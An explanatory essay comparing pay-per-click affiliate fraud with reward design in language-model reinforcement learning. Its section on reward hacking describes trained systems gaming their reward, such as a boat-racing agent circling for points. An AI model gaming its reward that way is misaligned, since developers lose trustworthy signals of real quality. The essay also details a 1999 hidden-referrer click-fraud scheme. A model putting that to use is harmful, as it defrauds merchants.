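# From pay-per-click to pay-per-sale: what affiliate fraud suggests about training AI on verified outcomes

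## How are affiliates paid, and how does a reward train an AI model?

Affiliate marketing is online advertising in which a merchant pays other websites, called affiliates, for sending it customers. For example, a film reviewer might link to a shop that sells the film and earn a few per cent when a reader buys it. In many programmes a third company, the affiliate network, tracks the referrals and handles the payments. In the early years of web commerce, many merchants paid for every click on such a link. Around 2000, affiliate programmes largely dropped that arrangement and paid only when a visitor signed up for or bought something.

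Developers of AI models face a related choice about what to reward. Part of training a modern language model is reinforcement learning, which scores the model's responses and adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more common. The score is called the reward, and a response might earn it by getting a favourable opinion or passing a test. The merchants' change of policy suggests that developers should reward only outcomes that are hard to fake. Whether this remedy would work in training depends on how each system turns a measurement into a payment or reward.

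### One purchase, from link to commission

*Exploring Risk and Fraud Scenarios in Affiliate Marketing Technologies* (Amarasekara and Mathrani, 2015) examines the affiliate programme of a car-rental company in New Zealand. One affiliate was a travel blog in Hong Kong with a page of tips on New Zealand, and the network was an American company.

A reader of the blog clicks a banner for car hire. The banner links to the network's server, and the link contains codes for the affiliate, the merchant and the offer. The server logs the click and places a tracking cookie, a small piece of data that the browser stores and sends back on later visits. The cookie contains an ID unique to this visitor. The server then forwards the browser to the rental company's page, usually too quickly for the visitor to notice. If the visitor books a car, a snippet of code on the payment-confirmation page sends the network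 the ID, a transaction number and the total price. The network searches its log for a click with the same ID. If it finds one, the blog earns a commission. Otherwise, the network treats the customer as having typed the company's address or come through a search engine, and no affiliate earns anything.

The match still works if the visitor leaves and books a week later, provided the cookie has not expired. Because the match depends on the cookie, some affiliates later began cookie stuffing, which means planting a cookie without a real referral.

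Neither the blog nor the merchant can see the whole process. The blog can count the clicks it sends but cannot see the bookings, so a dishonest merchant could underreport them. The merchant has to worry about affiliates who claim customers they never sent. Amarasekara and Mathrani liken the network's records to a third-party audit.

Customers often click links on several sites before they buy, so programmes need an attribution rule to decide which affiliate gets the credit. *No Please, After You*, Snyder and Kanich's study of affiliate traffic at an American university, says that online retailers generally credit only the most recent one. Under Amazon's *Associates Program Policies* (2026), a click on an affiliate's link opens a 24-hour window, which closes early if the customer places an order or arrives through another affiliate's link. The window in YouTube's programme is 30 days by default,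 and Google's *About commission eligibility* likewise says that the last creator with a qualifying click gets paid. A reviewer whose article persuaded somebody to buy a blender can therefore earn nothing if that person clicks a coupon site's link before putting the blender in the cart.

Amazon pays affiliates 4.5 per cent on kitchen goods, according to its *Associates Program Standard Commission Income Statement*, so a blender that costs $100 before tax and shipping earns the affiliate $4.50. Amazon credits the commission only once the customer has accepted delivery and paid in full, and the affiliate loses it if the customer cancels or returns the order. Amazon pays about 60 days after the end of the month, so a commission from 10 March arrives around the end of May.

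### Impressions, clicks, leads and sales

A purchase comes at the end of a series of events, and an advertiser can pay for any of them. An impression is one display of an advertisement. A click brings the viewer to the merchant's site. A lead is a sign-up or similar action short of a purchase, such as registering for a free trial. According to Edelman and Brandi (2015), in *Risk, Information, and Incentives in Online Affiliate Marketing*, advertisers mostly pay for banners when a site displays them and for search advertisements when somebody clicks, whereas an affiliate usually earns its fee, perhaps $5 or 10 per cent of the sale, only on a purchase. Some programmes pay for both leads and purchases. Amazon, for example, pays $5 for a free trial of Audible Premium Plus, its audiobook service, and $10 for a paid monthly membership.

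Suppose 10,000 people see a page with a merchant's advertisement and 100 of them click (Amarasekara and Mathrani cite an estimate that about one visitor in a hundred does). Three register for a trial, and two spend $100 each. The merchant can choose to pay per view, click, registration or sale, and can set the price so that the total is $9 in each case.

| Unit of payment | Price | Bill if two people buy | Bill if nobody buys |
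|---|---|---|---|
| Impression | $0.90 per thousand | $9 | $9 |
| Click | $0.09 | $9 | $9 |
| Lead | $3 | $9 | $9 |
| Sale | 4.5% of the price | $9 | $0 |

If nobody buys, a merchant who pays per sale owes no commission, and the affiliate has written the page and attracted 10,000 readers for free. The affiliate also carries risks it cannot control, since a broken checkout page or a bad price will cost it the commission on visitors who came ready to buy. Payment per lead splits the risk, because the affiliate loses if visitors do not register and the merchant loses if they register but never buy.

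This division of risk explains why merchants commonly accept affiliates they have never met, with few assets and no established reputation, sometimes in remote countries. Edelman and Brandi write that merchants see little downside in paying a commission as long as somebody has made a purchase.

### How a reward changes a model

A language model is a program that takes some text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. To write a response, it draws a token using these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Multiplying the probabilities of the drawn tokens gives the probability of the whole response, so researchers call the model a policy, meaning a rule that makes some responses likely and others rare. Developers first train the model to predict large amounts of existing text, then use reinforcement learning. *Automating Formal Verification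 with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes the basic loop, in which the policy generates a response to a prompt, the response receives a single number as its reward, and an update makes successful responses more probable.

The Chinese company DeepSeek published the details of one such run in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). At each training step a model with the name DeepSeek-R1-Zero received 32 questions and wrote 16 responses to each. A program scored every response. The training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), then compared each score with the others for the same question:

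$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of response $i$, std is the standard deviation of the 16 rewards, and $A_i$ is the response's "advantage", or how much better or worse it did than the other responses. If 4 of the 16 responses to a maths problem are right, and the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct response then has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The update changes the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its probabilities, to make the correct responses somewhat more likely and the wrong ones somewhat less likely. The algorithm also limits the size of each update and penalises the model for moving far from a reference copy of itself.

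The model learns only from differences in reward within the group. If all 16 responses are right, or all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question, as *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (2026) points out. All the tokens in a response also share one advantage, so if a response makes a mistake halfway through but still reaches the right answer, training reinforces the mistake along with the rest.

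This signal is crude, but it works. During training, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for American secondary-school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the company gave the model no worked solutions to imitate before this training.

### Where the reward comes from

The simplest way to produce a reward is to have a person read the response and rate it. But DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained for 10,400 steps with 512 responses in each, or about 5.3 million responses in total. No team of people could rate that many during training, so developers automate the rating.

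Where people's opinion is what counts, developers build a reward model. People look at pairs of responses to the same prompt and choose the better of the two, and a separate model learns from their choices to give each response a score. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey of the field, give the standard recipe, which uses the Bradley–Terry formula to tie scores to choices:

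$$P(\text{a person prefers A to B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

If the scores $s_A$ and $s_B$ are equal, A and B are equally likely to be chosen. If $s_A$ is higher by 1, about 73 per cent of choices should go to A. After this training, the reward model can score any number of responses that no person has read.

Some developers also replace the human raters with a language model. DeepSeek-R1, the sister model of R1-Zero, also had to handle everyday queries, and for these the company trained a reward model for helpfulness on 66,000 pairs of responses. An earlier language model, DeepSeek-V3, compared each pair four times, with the order of the two responses shuffled. The reward model's scores therefore predict how one model would rate another model's responses, and they reflect people's preferences only indirectly.

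A verifier, by contrast, is a program that applies a fixed test. For maths problems with a known answer, DeepSeek required the model to put its final answer in a set format, such as inside a box, so that a simple rule could check it. For programming problems, DeepSeek checked the model's code with a compiler and prepared test cases. A proof checker, which checks a formal proof line by line, is also a verifier. *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes such evaluation as automated and deterministic, meaning that the same response always gets the same score. Researchers call these scores verifiable rewards, and they call training on them reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

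Verifiers usually take little compute to run. When a real test takes a lot, developers may mix the two kinds of reward, as *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) does. In that work, each response is a proposal for improving a language model, and only a compute-intensive training experiment can show whether the proposal works. The method uses a model's prediction of the experiment's result as the reward, and periodically runs selected experiments to correct the predictions.

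### Reward hacking

A model can increase its reward, from any source, without doing what its developers wanted. This is called reward hacking. In a well-known case from 2016, researchers at OpenAI trained a program to play *CoastRunners*, a boat-racing video game. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none for progress around the course, but the researchers had assumed that the score would reflect how well the program raced. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) reports that the program found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track, yet its score was on average 20 per cent higher than that of human players. The score was an accurate count of points, with no learned grader to fool, but it did not measure how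 well the program raced.

Wang and colleagues define this formally. Let $r^*(x, y)$ be the true quality of response $y$ to prompt $x$, judged by the developers' own standards, and let $\tilde{r}(x, y)$ be the reward used in training. Nobody can observe $r^*$ directly. Reward hacking occurs when training shifts probability towards responses that maximise $\tilde{r}$ while $r^*$ gets worse. In the boat race, $\tilde{r}$ was the points and $r^*$ was a quick finish. Early in training, a high reward tends to go with real quality, and the two diverge only as the optimisation gets stronger, so a rising reward at the start is weak evidence about quality later on.

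Merchants and AI developers both reward a measurement that stands in for what they want. According to *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), user ratings stand in for helpful conversation in AI training, and passing unit tests (short programs that check pieces of code) stands in for working code. In affiliate marketing, a click stands in for a customer's interest, and a purchase with a matching cookie stands in for an incremental sale, one that would not have happened without the affiliate. The purchase is much closer to what the merchant wants, but the network's log shows only that the customer clicked and later bought, and the customer might have bought anyway. Similarly, a verifier that compares final answers gives a lucky guess the same reward as a sound derivation.

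## Did click fraud cause affiliate programmes to stop paying for clicks?

Click fraud seems to be only part of the reason some affiliate programmes stopped paying for clicks, although it is the usual explanation. Clicks were easy to fake, and in 1999 a group of computer scientists showed how to do it with very little risk of discovery. But the best-known affiliate programme had never paid for clicks, and some of the programmes that stopped paying for them complained mostly about real visitors who bought nothing. Search engines also had plenty of click fraud, yet they continued to charge by the click.

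### How affiliates faked clicks

When somebody follows a link, the browser requests a page from the merchant's server and includes the address of the page where the link was. In a simple pay-per-click programme, the server counted these requests and the merchant paid each affiliate for its total. *On the security of pay-per-click and other Web advertising schemes* (Anupam, Mayer and colleagues, 1999) calls any false addition to that total hit inflation and describes the ways to produce it.

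The crudest form of click fraud was a program that sent the same request repeatedly. Most merchants guarded against this by paying only once per IP address, the number that identifies a connection to the internet. The rule also cost honest affiliates money, because AOL and some other providers passed their subscribers' traffic through shared addresses, so many customers could look like one. A cheat could get round the rule by forging addresses, but then the merchant's reply did not reach the cheat's computer. Merchants could detect the forgery because no browser requested the pictures on the page.

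So affiliates more often used real visitors to fake clicks. An affiliate's page could make every visitor's browser open the merchant's page automatically, sometimes in a window hidden behind the one the visitor was reading. The request came from the visitor's own browser and IP address. A suspicious merchant could still catch the affiliate by opening the affiliate's page and watching what happened.

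Anupam and colleagues found a way to defeat that check with two websites. Suppose a fraudster owns a popular jokes page and a small site about hi-fi equipment, and has enrolled only the hi-fi site in a merchant's programme. When somebody opens the jokes page, hidden code makes their browser fetch the hi-fi page invisibly, in a request that lists the jokes page as its origin. When the hi-fi site's server detects that origin, it returns an altered page that makes the browser fetch the merchant's page, also invisibly. The merchant's server receives a request from a real browser that lists the hi-fi page as its origin, so it credits the hi-fi site with a click. Anybody who reaches the hi-fi page another way, including the merchant's staff, gets an ordinary page with an ordinary advertisement. The method worked when the researchers tested it on Netscape Navigator and Internet Explorer, the main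 browsers at the time.

The profits could be large. According to Anupam and colleagues, between 1 and 3 per cent of people who saw a banner normally clicked on it, whereas the attack would register a click for nearly 100 per cent of visitors to the jokes page. One network paid websites ten cents a click, according to InternetNews' *MyComputer.com Launches Pay-Per-Click Ad Network*. At that price, a thousand visitors would earn an honest site $1 to $3 and the cheat about $100. A cheat with ten enrolled sites, each in a different programme, could turn every visit into ten clicks and earn about $1,000 from the same thousand visitors.

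A merchant who could see how often the advertisement appeared might question a click rate above about 5 per cent. The researchers described how the cheat could avoid this by enrolling the hi-fi site with 20 merchants, showing all 20 advertisements to each hidden visitor and faking a click on one at random. Each merchant would see a click rate of about 5 per cent, and the cheat would still be paid for a click on every visit.

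Inspecting the hi-fi site is useless, because the evidence is on the jokes page and the merchant has no reason to connect the two. To find the jokes page, the merchant would have to search the whole web for pages that lead to the hi-fi site. An existing search engine would not help much, since the cheat can show search engines a harmless version of the jokes page and can add a third or fourth site to the chain.

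The best defence the researchers could suggest was for merchants to watch what visitors did after they arrived. A visitor who clicks further into the site or fills in a form is probably real, but one who does nothing may be fake or may have disliked the page and closed it. The merchant can therefore gather statistical evidence against an affiliate that cheats on a large scale, but cannot prove the fraud. The researchers point out that payment per lead or per sale applies the same principle, because the merchant pays only when the visitor does more than arrive.

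Anupam and colleagues predicted that the attack, if it became common, would speed up the move to those two forms of payment. Some programmes had already switched, and the researchers presumed that those merchants simply wanted better visitors.

### Why each programme paid as it did

Payment per sale did not begin as a response to problems with paying for clicks. CDNow, an online record shop, was sharing revenue with music websites in 1994, through what its founders describe as an informal programme. Amazon launched its Associates programme in July 1996 and paid a commission on books. *History of Affiliate Marketing*, published by the trade site ClickZ in November 2000, repeats the legend that Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, got the idea at a cocktail party from a woman who wanted to sell books about divorce on her website. Whether or not the story is true, it describes a shop looking for more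 outlets, and such a shop would naturally pay on sales.

The usual story, that fraud ended payment per click, holds for pornographic websites. Insiders told ClickZ that one of them, Cybererotica, was among the first websites to run an affiliate programme, and it paid by the click. John Distasio of CyberFoxes, another pornography business, said that his company's programme also paid per click when it started in 1996, but gave this up because of the volume of fraud. It then paid affiliates half of what each new subscriber spent and half of every monthly renewal. Distasio also said that no adult site still paid for clicks by late 2000. We have only his word for that claim about his competitors, but his account of CyberFoxes is the clearest statement by any programme that fraud made it change.

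Microsoft's case is harder to interpret. Its ClickTrade service let small businesses set up an affiliate programme for free and choose whether to pay by the click, the lead or the sale. ClickTrade started in 1997, and Microsoft acquired it by buying LinkExchange, an advertising company, in November 1998. A month later, Microsoft's *LinkExchange Unveils Revenue Avenue* (1998) advertised a hub built around the service, with more than 1,000 programmes and over 30,000 website owners. By early 2000 ClickTrade had more than 120,000 affiliate sites. That March, Directions on Microsoft's *Pay-Per-Click Affiliate Program Discontinued* (2000) reported that ClickTrade had dropped payment per click and kept the other two options.

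The trade press could not explain the decision. ClickZ's *Powering an Affiliate Program*, written at about that time, says only that ClickTrade stopped handling paid clicks "for some reason". Shrinking advertising budgets cannot be the explanation, because the decision was reported just before technology shares began to collapse and advertisers began to cut spending. Customers were also still interested. Hundreds of sites looked for another company to handle paid clicks, and so many chose a small rival, clickXchange, that its home page carried a notice about the strain on its capacity. ClickTrade charged a fee of 30 per cent of affiliates' earnings, so Microsoft was giving up income on every click, honest or fake. The cost of policing clicks would be a good reason to do that, but this is a guess.

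The advertisers who moved to clickXchange had to do some policing. When Stavs (2001) asked on WebmasterWorld, a forum for people who run websites, about paying a few cents per click, an experienced member replied that clickXchange was a fair to good service but that fraudulent clicks came up whenever people discussed it. The member also warned that three cents a click could add up to thousands of dollars, and that even honest affiliates could send enough traffic to frighten a merchant.

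The music magazine Rolling Stone had trouble with clicks from real people. In early 1999 the company behind its website launched an affiliate programme called Steal Our Sites, which paid other sites for sending readers. Jessica Linker, the programme's coordinator, described it in ClickZ's *How RollingStone.com Turned CPC Into ROI*. A few affiliates sent most of the clicks, and many of those affiliates were reward sites, which give people points or money for clicking. The company called the visitors "one-click wonders" because they clicked to earn their reward and left. When the internet boom ended and the company had to justify its spending, it found that these visitors seldom looked at a second page or came back. It closed the programme near the end of 2000.

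Linker does not mention fraud in the interview, but the columnist who interviewed her counts an end to "endless fraud enforcement" among the benefits of closing the programme. Rolling Stone replaced the payments with free photographs, reviews and news about affiliates' favourite artists, rather than switching to paying per sale. Linker said that traffic then more than doubled each month and that the new visitors stayed longer. A magazine that wants readers has no obvious sale to pay for, so it needed another way to deter affiliates who only wanted money.

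Commission Junction, an affiliate network with 1,800 advertisers, announced in June 2001 that it would end pay-per-click that August. Advertisers had until the end of July to convert their programmes or leave. Its chief executive, Lex Sisney, told them in a letter that traffic did not give a business new customers, and a spokeswoman said that clicks were not turning into leads or sales. MediaPost's *AdNetwork Focus* (2002) reports that the company gave the same explanation a year later, saying that payment per click had brought traffic but not consumers.

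However, Commission Junction was also trying to become profitable by the end of the year. ClickZ's *Commission Junction Revamping Policies to Cut Costs* treats the end of pay-per-click as part of that effort and does not mention fraud. The company had just dismissed 37 per cent of its 160 employees and was closing four of its five foreign offices. It raised its fee from 20 to 30 per cent of what affiliates earned, with a minimum of 30 cents per lead or sale, three times what MyComputer.com's network paid per click. In ClickZ's interpretation, some advertisers had been using Commission Junction as a cheap way to buy banner traffic, which loaded its computers and earned it very little. InternetNews' *Commission Junction Finds New Channel in bCentral* also describes the changes as a way to raise revenue and cut costs.

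### How much fraud explains

According to these histories, fraud was the deciding reason to stop paying for clicks at CyberFoxes and perhaps across the pornography business, but only a nuisance at Rolling Stone. ClickTrade's reason is unknown. Commission Junction gave a different reason, but its silence about fraud proves little, because a network that sells access to affiliates would hardly want to announce that many of them were cheating.

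Fake clicks are hard to separate from real clicks that don't lead to sales, because both look the same in a merchant's accounts. The merchant in the earlier example spent $9 on 100 clicks and made two sales. If a cheating affiliate adds 100 fake clicks, or a reward site adds 100 clicks from bored people collecting points, the merchant pays $18 for the same two sales. When Commission Junction said that clicks were not converting, some of those clicks may well have been fakes of the kind Anupam and colleagues described, but neither the network nor its merchants could have said how many.

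Even with complete information, the answer would depend on what counts as fraud. Rolling Stone's one-click wonders were real people who clicked only because somebody was paying them to. Alexander Tuzhilin's *The Lane's Gifts v. Google Report*, a court-related study from 2006, lists people who pay others to click among the sources of invalid clicks. By that standard, much of Rolling Stone's traffic was invalid, and fraud, or something close to it, helped end the programme. If fraud means only clicks that no person made, CyberFoxes is the only case supported by a clear statement, and even there nobody recorded the kind of fraud.

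A flat price per click would have caused problems even if every affiliate had been honest. After the change, Commission Junction published what clicks earned in commission across its network, and MediaPost reported a range of $1 to $50 per hundred clicks, or one cent to fifty cents each. Part of that spread must come from what the merchants sold, since a mortgage brings a bigger commission than a paperback. Still, a merchant who offers every affiliate ten cents a click will overpay those whose visitors rarely buy and lose those whose visitors often do. Lowering the price makes this worse, because the good affiliates leave first, while cheats will stay at any price because their clicks cost almost nothing to produce. A commission on sales pays affiliates according to what their visitors buy, without anyone having to inspect them.

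Edelman and Brandi note that advertisers were complaining about money wasted up front long before the web. Fraud made the problem worse, and the end of the boom made merchants look at it. Merchants moved to paying for sales because clicks were a poor measure of what they wanted. The ease of faking clicks was one of several reasons for that, so the precedent is a little different from the one people usually cite.

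The change was also incomplete, since clickXchange and others kept selling clicks. *Mastering Your Website*, a 2012 guide by John Colascione, reported that 80 per cent of affiliate programmes paid per sale or by a share of revenue, 19 per cent per action (which includes leads) and 1 per cent per click or impression. These figures still circulate, but they are too old to describe today's market and too late to show how quickly programmes changed around 2000.

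### Why search engines kept the click

In February 2002, six months after Commission Junction stopped handling paid clicks, Google started charging for them. Until then its advertisers had paid for impressions. Under the new system an advertiser chose the search terms that would bring up its advertisement, set a maximum price per click and competed with other advertisers for a place on the page. The search company Overture had sold clicks in much the same way since the late 1990s. For these companies the click was a stricter test than the impression, because it showed that somebody had at least noticed the advertisement.

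Search advertising created a new motive for fraud, to hurt a competitor. Tuzhilin gives the example of an accounting firm that will pay up to $10 a click to appear beside searches for "tax return" and spends no more than $100 a day. At $10 a click, a rival can exhaust that budget with ten clicks. The firm's advertisement then disappears until the next day, and the rival moves up the page and may pay less for its own clicks.

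Websites again had a motive to inflate clicks after March 2003, when Google launched AdSense, which places advertisements on other people's websites and gives the owners a share of the money. A blogger in AdSense is in almost the same position as an affiliate on a pay-per-click programme, and Tuzhilin found the same result. AdSense sites produced a much higher percentage of invalid clicks than rival advertisers did. Most came from small, self-registered sites such as blogs, and very few came from large publishers with reputations to protect, such as the *New York Times*. Google's own results pages didn't create this motive because Google paid no outside website for those clicks.

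Google's finance chief, George Reyes, nevertheless called click fraud "the biggest threat to the Internet economy". *Pay-Per-Percentage of Impressions*, a 2005 paper by Microsoft researcher Goodman, opens with that quote and proposes to remove the threat by selling advertisers a share of all impressions. An advertiser might pay a dollar for a tenth of the impressions for "camera" for a week. If there are 1,000 real searches and 500 fake ones, the advertiser gets about 100 real impressions and 50 fake ones. Without the fakes it would have got the same 100 real impressions for the same dollar, so a rival gains nothing by faking searches. The search engine doesn't need to identify the fake searches, but it must pick the advertisement at random each time, since a rival who could predict the order would use fake searches to skip other advertisers' turns.

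Google chose to police the clicks instead. Some advertisers thought it did this badly, and a class action in the name of one of them, Lane's Gifts, led to a $90 million settlement, which Google agreed to in March 2006. ClickZ's *Google’s Click-Fraud Efforts Deemed ‘Reasonable’* says the settlement let an outside expert examine the company's methods. The expert was Tuzhilin, a professor at New York University's Stern business school. He visited Google three times, interviewed more than a dozen employees and, according to the school, filed his report with the court in Texarkana, Arkansas, on 21 July.

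He describes several layers of defence. Automatic filters check each click soon after it happens and discard the invalid ones, so that the advertiser never pays for them. Most of the filters are simple rules, such as one that discards the second click of a double-click. Other software then searches more slowly for suspicious patterns, and a team of about two dozen people investigates by hand, sometimes after an advertiser complains. If they find invalid clicks that the filters missed, Google refunds the money and the engineers try to improve the filters. The aim is to make cheating cost more than it brings in, so that cheats go elsewhere.

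Google launched its pay-per-click advertising with three filters for invalid clicks and added none for about a year and a half. Until March 2005 it also charged for both halves of a double-click, although the second click showed no new interest in buying. Tuzhilin could not see why the company took so long to stop. The change cost Google enough revenue for its managers to discuss the financial effect beforehand. This showed a conflict of interest, because a search engine earns money from every invalid click it fails to filter out. Apart from this case and one query about an important customer's address, Tuzhilin found that engineers set the filters without pressure from the business side.

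Tuzhilin concluded that Google's efforts were "reasonable", but he could not say how much fraud got through, and he argued that nobody could. Whether a click is valid depends on why the person made it. Somebody who clicks on an advertisement, leaves, and returns ten seconds later may be comparing prices or wasting the advertiser's money, and the log looks the same either way. Google can write rules to sort such cases, but it cannot publish them because cheats would study them. Advertisers cannot check their bills while the rules stay secret. He calls this the Fundamental Problem of invalid clicks.

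Tuzhilin's verdict therefore rests on indirect evidence. For example, when engineers added a new filter, the existing ones had already caught all but 2 or 3 per cent of the invalid clicks it could detect. The later checks also found few invalid clicks that the filters had missed. Both findings are consistent with a good system, but also with one in which every layer missed the same invalid clicks, and Tuzhilin admits that the second could mean the later checks were weak. He thought the approach acceptable partly because Google could reverse the damage by refunding advertisers. He contrasts this with detecting viruses or terrorists, where a late correction is no use.

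Goodman points out that advertisers could abuse refunds. An advertisement that attracted more clicks earned a better position on the page, so an advertiser could click on its own advertisement to improve its position, then report the clicks as fraud and ask for its money back.

### Google's trial of payment per action

Google was also testing the affiliates' remedy, payment per action, by June 2006, and it opened a trial to selected American advertisers in March 2007. Google's *pay per action beta test* (2007) gives the example of an advertiser who pays $1 when a visitor fills in a form and $5 when a visitor buys something. But the advertisements appeared only on other people's websites, whose owners could choose which ones to carry. Google's *Pay-per-action beta* (2007) confirms that they never ran on Google.com or its partner search sites, so the company did not test payment per action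 in its main business.

Website owners had argued about the idea from the start in a WebmasterWorld thread, *Google AdSense Testing Cost Per Action* (alika, 2006). The owner of a travel site, who already earned more from affiliate programmes than from AdSense, expected review sites to like it, because their readers are about to buy something, and news sites to avoid it. The owner also noted that many advertisers close their sales in person or by telephone, where tracking code can't record them, and would rather pay for clicks. Another member objected that website owners would carry too much of the risk, since a purchase made days later or on a different computer might not be recorded. The travel site's owner compared fake clicks to shoplifting, which shops tolerate as long as they make money. A critic replied that the comparison was too generous to pay-per-click, because a business that buys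 clicks takes on a risk of theft on top of all the usual ones.

The trial ended in August 2008. Google's *We are retiring the pay-per-action beta* (2008) says that the company had acquired an affiliate network when it bought DoubleClick and no longer needed two similar products. The announcement contains no results, so the closure is not evidence that payment per action failed. Advertisers who wanted to pay per action could join the affiliate network.

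For everybody else Google recommended a tool called the Conversion Optimizer, which kept payment per click but tied the price to sales. The advertiser named the most it wanted to pay for a sale, and the software used the campaign's past results to set a bid for each auction. In outline:

$$\text{bid per click} = \text{target cost per sale} \times \text{expected sales per click}$$

A merchant who will pay $4.50 for a sale and gets two sales from every 100 clicks should bid nine cents per click. If fake clicks then double the traffic without adding sales, the expected rate falls to one sale per 100 clicks and the bid to 4.5 cents. The merchant pays for 200 clicks but still spends $9 on two sales. The software can calculate this bid without determining which clicks were fake or why the others produced no sale, a question Tuzhilin thought unanswerable.

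An affiliate programme that paid every affiliate the same price could not do this, because a price cut would hurt good and bad affiliates alike. A search engine can set a separate price for each auction. But the correction relies on past results, so a rival who clicks ten times in a morning can still use up the day's budget before the bid adjusts.

This makes search advertising a weaker counterexample than it first appears. It shows that a business can use an easily faked measurement if it filters out the obvious fakes, refunds some of the rest and keeps checking the price against something harder to fake. But that last step requires sales figures, and Tuzhilin found in 2006 that many advertisers chose not to share theirs with Google.

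## What makes a sale more expensive to fake than a click?

To fake a sale, somebody has to pay the merchant, and the commission returns only a small part of that money. Apart from the payment, a fake sale is no harder to produce than a fake click, since anybody can fill in an order form. The protection therefore fails if the merchant never receives the money or has to give it back.

### When a fake pays

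Suppose an affiliate considers faking a click, a lead or a sale. The fake costs $c$ to produce, whether or not anybody notices it. With probability $q$ the merchant catches it, refuses to pay and imposes a penalty worth $F$, for example by closing the affiliate's account. Otherwise the affiliate receives the payment $b$. On average the fake makes a profit when

$$(1 - q)\,b > c + qF$$

The left side is the expected payment, and the right side is the cost plus the expected penalty. Rearranging gives the detection rate below which cheating pays:

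$$q < \frac{b - c}{b + F}$$

*Online Advertising Fraud* (Daswani, Mysen and colleagues, 2008), a book chapter from the Google team that polices clicks, reports that criminals rent out hijacked computers for cents per machine per week. At ten cents a week, a machine that clicks on five advertisements a day produces 35 clicks for about 0.3 cents each. If each click pays ten cents and the merchant can only refuse payment, the penalty is zero, and faking clicks is profitable unless the merchant catches more than 97 per cent of them.

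People can click too. Someone who takes ten seconds to open a page and click would earn $36 an hour at ten cents a click. Daswani and colleagues calculated that even one cent every 20 seconds earns $1.80 an hour, which they thought could support a person in some developing countries.

A penalty greatly reduces the share of fakes a merchant must catch to make faking unprofitable. If every detected fake cost the affiliate a dollar, that share would be only about 9 per cent. But a cheat who loses an account can open another under a different name, so in practice the penalty is often just the loss of unpaid commission.

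An 8 per cent commission on a $50 order pays $4. An affiliate that buys the item through its own link therefore spends $46 after commission, and it profits only if it can resell the item for more than that. If the item resells for $35, the fake sale costs $15 and earns $4, a loss of $11. In this case the merchant needs no filters or investigators, because the affiliate loses money even if nobody catches it.

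For any price $P$, commission rate $r$ and resale value $v$, an undetected self-purchase pays only when

$$v > (1 - r)P$$

An affiliate that returns the item instead of reselling it gets back the full $50 it paid. It also keeps the $4 commission unless the merchant cancels it, as Amazon does.

A self-purchase that the affiliate doesn't return also does the merchant little harm. If the item cost the merchant $35, the merchant still makes $11 after commission, and the affiliate has in effect received a discount. With a fake click, the merchant pays ten cents and receives nothing.

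Faking a sale can lose money even when the cheat controls both sides of it. According to Edelman and Brandi, in 2006 and 2007 eBay paid affiliates up to 75 per cent of its revenue from a referred purchase. If an affiliate had repeatedly sold a lamp to a friend through its own link, the pair would have lost at least a quarter of eBay's fee each time.

### What merchants pay for each action

Merchants usually pay affiliates more when the customer has to do more. The best recent figures come from *Partnërka in Crime* (Le Pochat, Ballard and colleagues, 2025), which studied deceptive offers, such as useless diet pills, fake dating sites and sham investment platforms. The sellers behind these offers recruit affiliates in the same way as honest merchants. The study covers nearly 450,000 offers, collected between March 2020 and September 2024 from the search sites that affiliates use to find work,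 and excludes reputable brands as far as possible.

| What the customer must do | Median payment to the affiliate |
|---|---|
| Install an app | $0.50 |
| Give contact details | $2.00 |
| Give contact details and confirm them | $2.95 |
| Order something and pay on delivery | $15.35 |
| Pay by credit card | $21.20 |
| Deposit money | $165.70 |

These are advertised rates, and they depend mostly on what each customer is worth to the merchant, so they don't measure how hard each action is to fake. But the gap between the rates for card and cash-on-delivery purchases may partly reflect the risk of not getting paid. A merchant can charge a card before shipping, whereas a customer who promised cash may refuse the parcel at the door. Le Pochat and colleagues suggest this explanation but also note that cash on delivery is common in poorer countries, where all payments to affiliates are lower.

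A higher payment also gives cheats more to gain, so it makes fraud worse unless the cost of faking rises with it. Edelman and Brandi mention the risk that a website paid for sign-ups will fill in the form with names from a telephone book. That costs little more than a fake click, but at the median rate it pays $2, twenty times as much as a ten-cent click. A merchant who switches from paying for clicks to paying for leads may therefore attract more fraud. According to ClickZ's *eBay's Temporary Insanity at Affiliates' Expense*, companies in 2000 were paying two dollars or more for a name and an address that was probably false.

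Daswani and colleagues likewise argue that payment per action in general may be no safer than payment per click if the action costs little to perform. In their example, a website owner who earns a fee for each download of a program's trial version can simply download it themselves.

Faking a sale may be profitable even when the customer has to make a real payment. The sham investment platforms usually required a deposit of at least $250, yet the median payment to affiliates for offers with "crypto" in the name was $550. At those rates, an affiliate who deposited its own $250 would come out $300 ahead even if it never got the deposit back. Le Pochat and colleagues do not report that affiliates did this. They think the platforms paid so much because the platforms expected victims to hand over far more later. A commission normally protects a merchant because it is smaller than the sum already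 received, but a merchant who pays more than that in expectation of later payments loses this protection.

The American credit card company NextCard took a similar risk with a real product. According to Dunn (2002), *More Customers or Better Customers?*, it paid affiliates about $30 for each approved customer and gathered about 800,000 customers with a programme that marketers admired. Joke sites, astrology sites and bulk e-mailers promoted the card. NextCard approved people with poor credit records, and when the economy weakened, federal regulators made it set aside more money against bad debts. Another bank eventually absorbed it. The customers were real people who wanted a credit card, but NextCard had paid affiliates for them before it knew whether they would repay what they borrowed.

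### eBay's bids for points

eBay's affiliate programme initially looked like a bargain. When it started in April 2000, eBay paid affiliates $3 for each new registered user. ClickZ's *eBay's Second Affiliate Program* (2001) reports that eBay raised the payment to $4 in March 2001, when a new user cost the company $14 on average across all its marketing.

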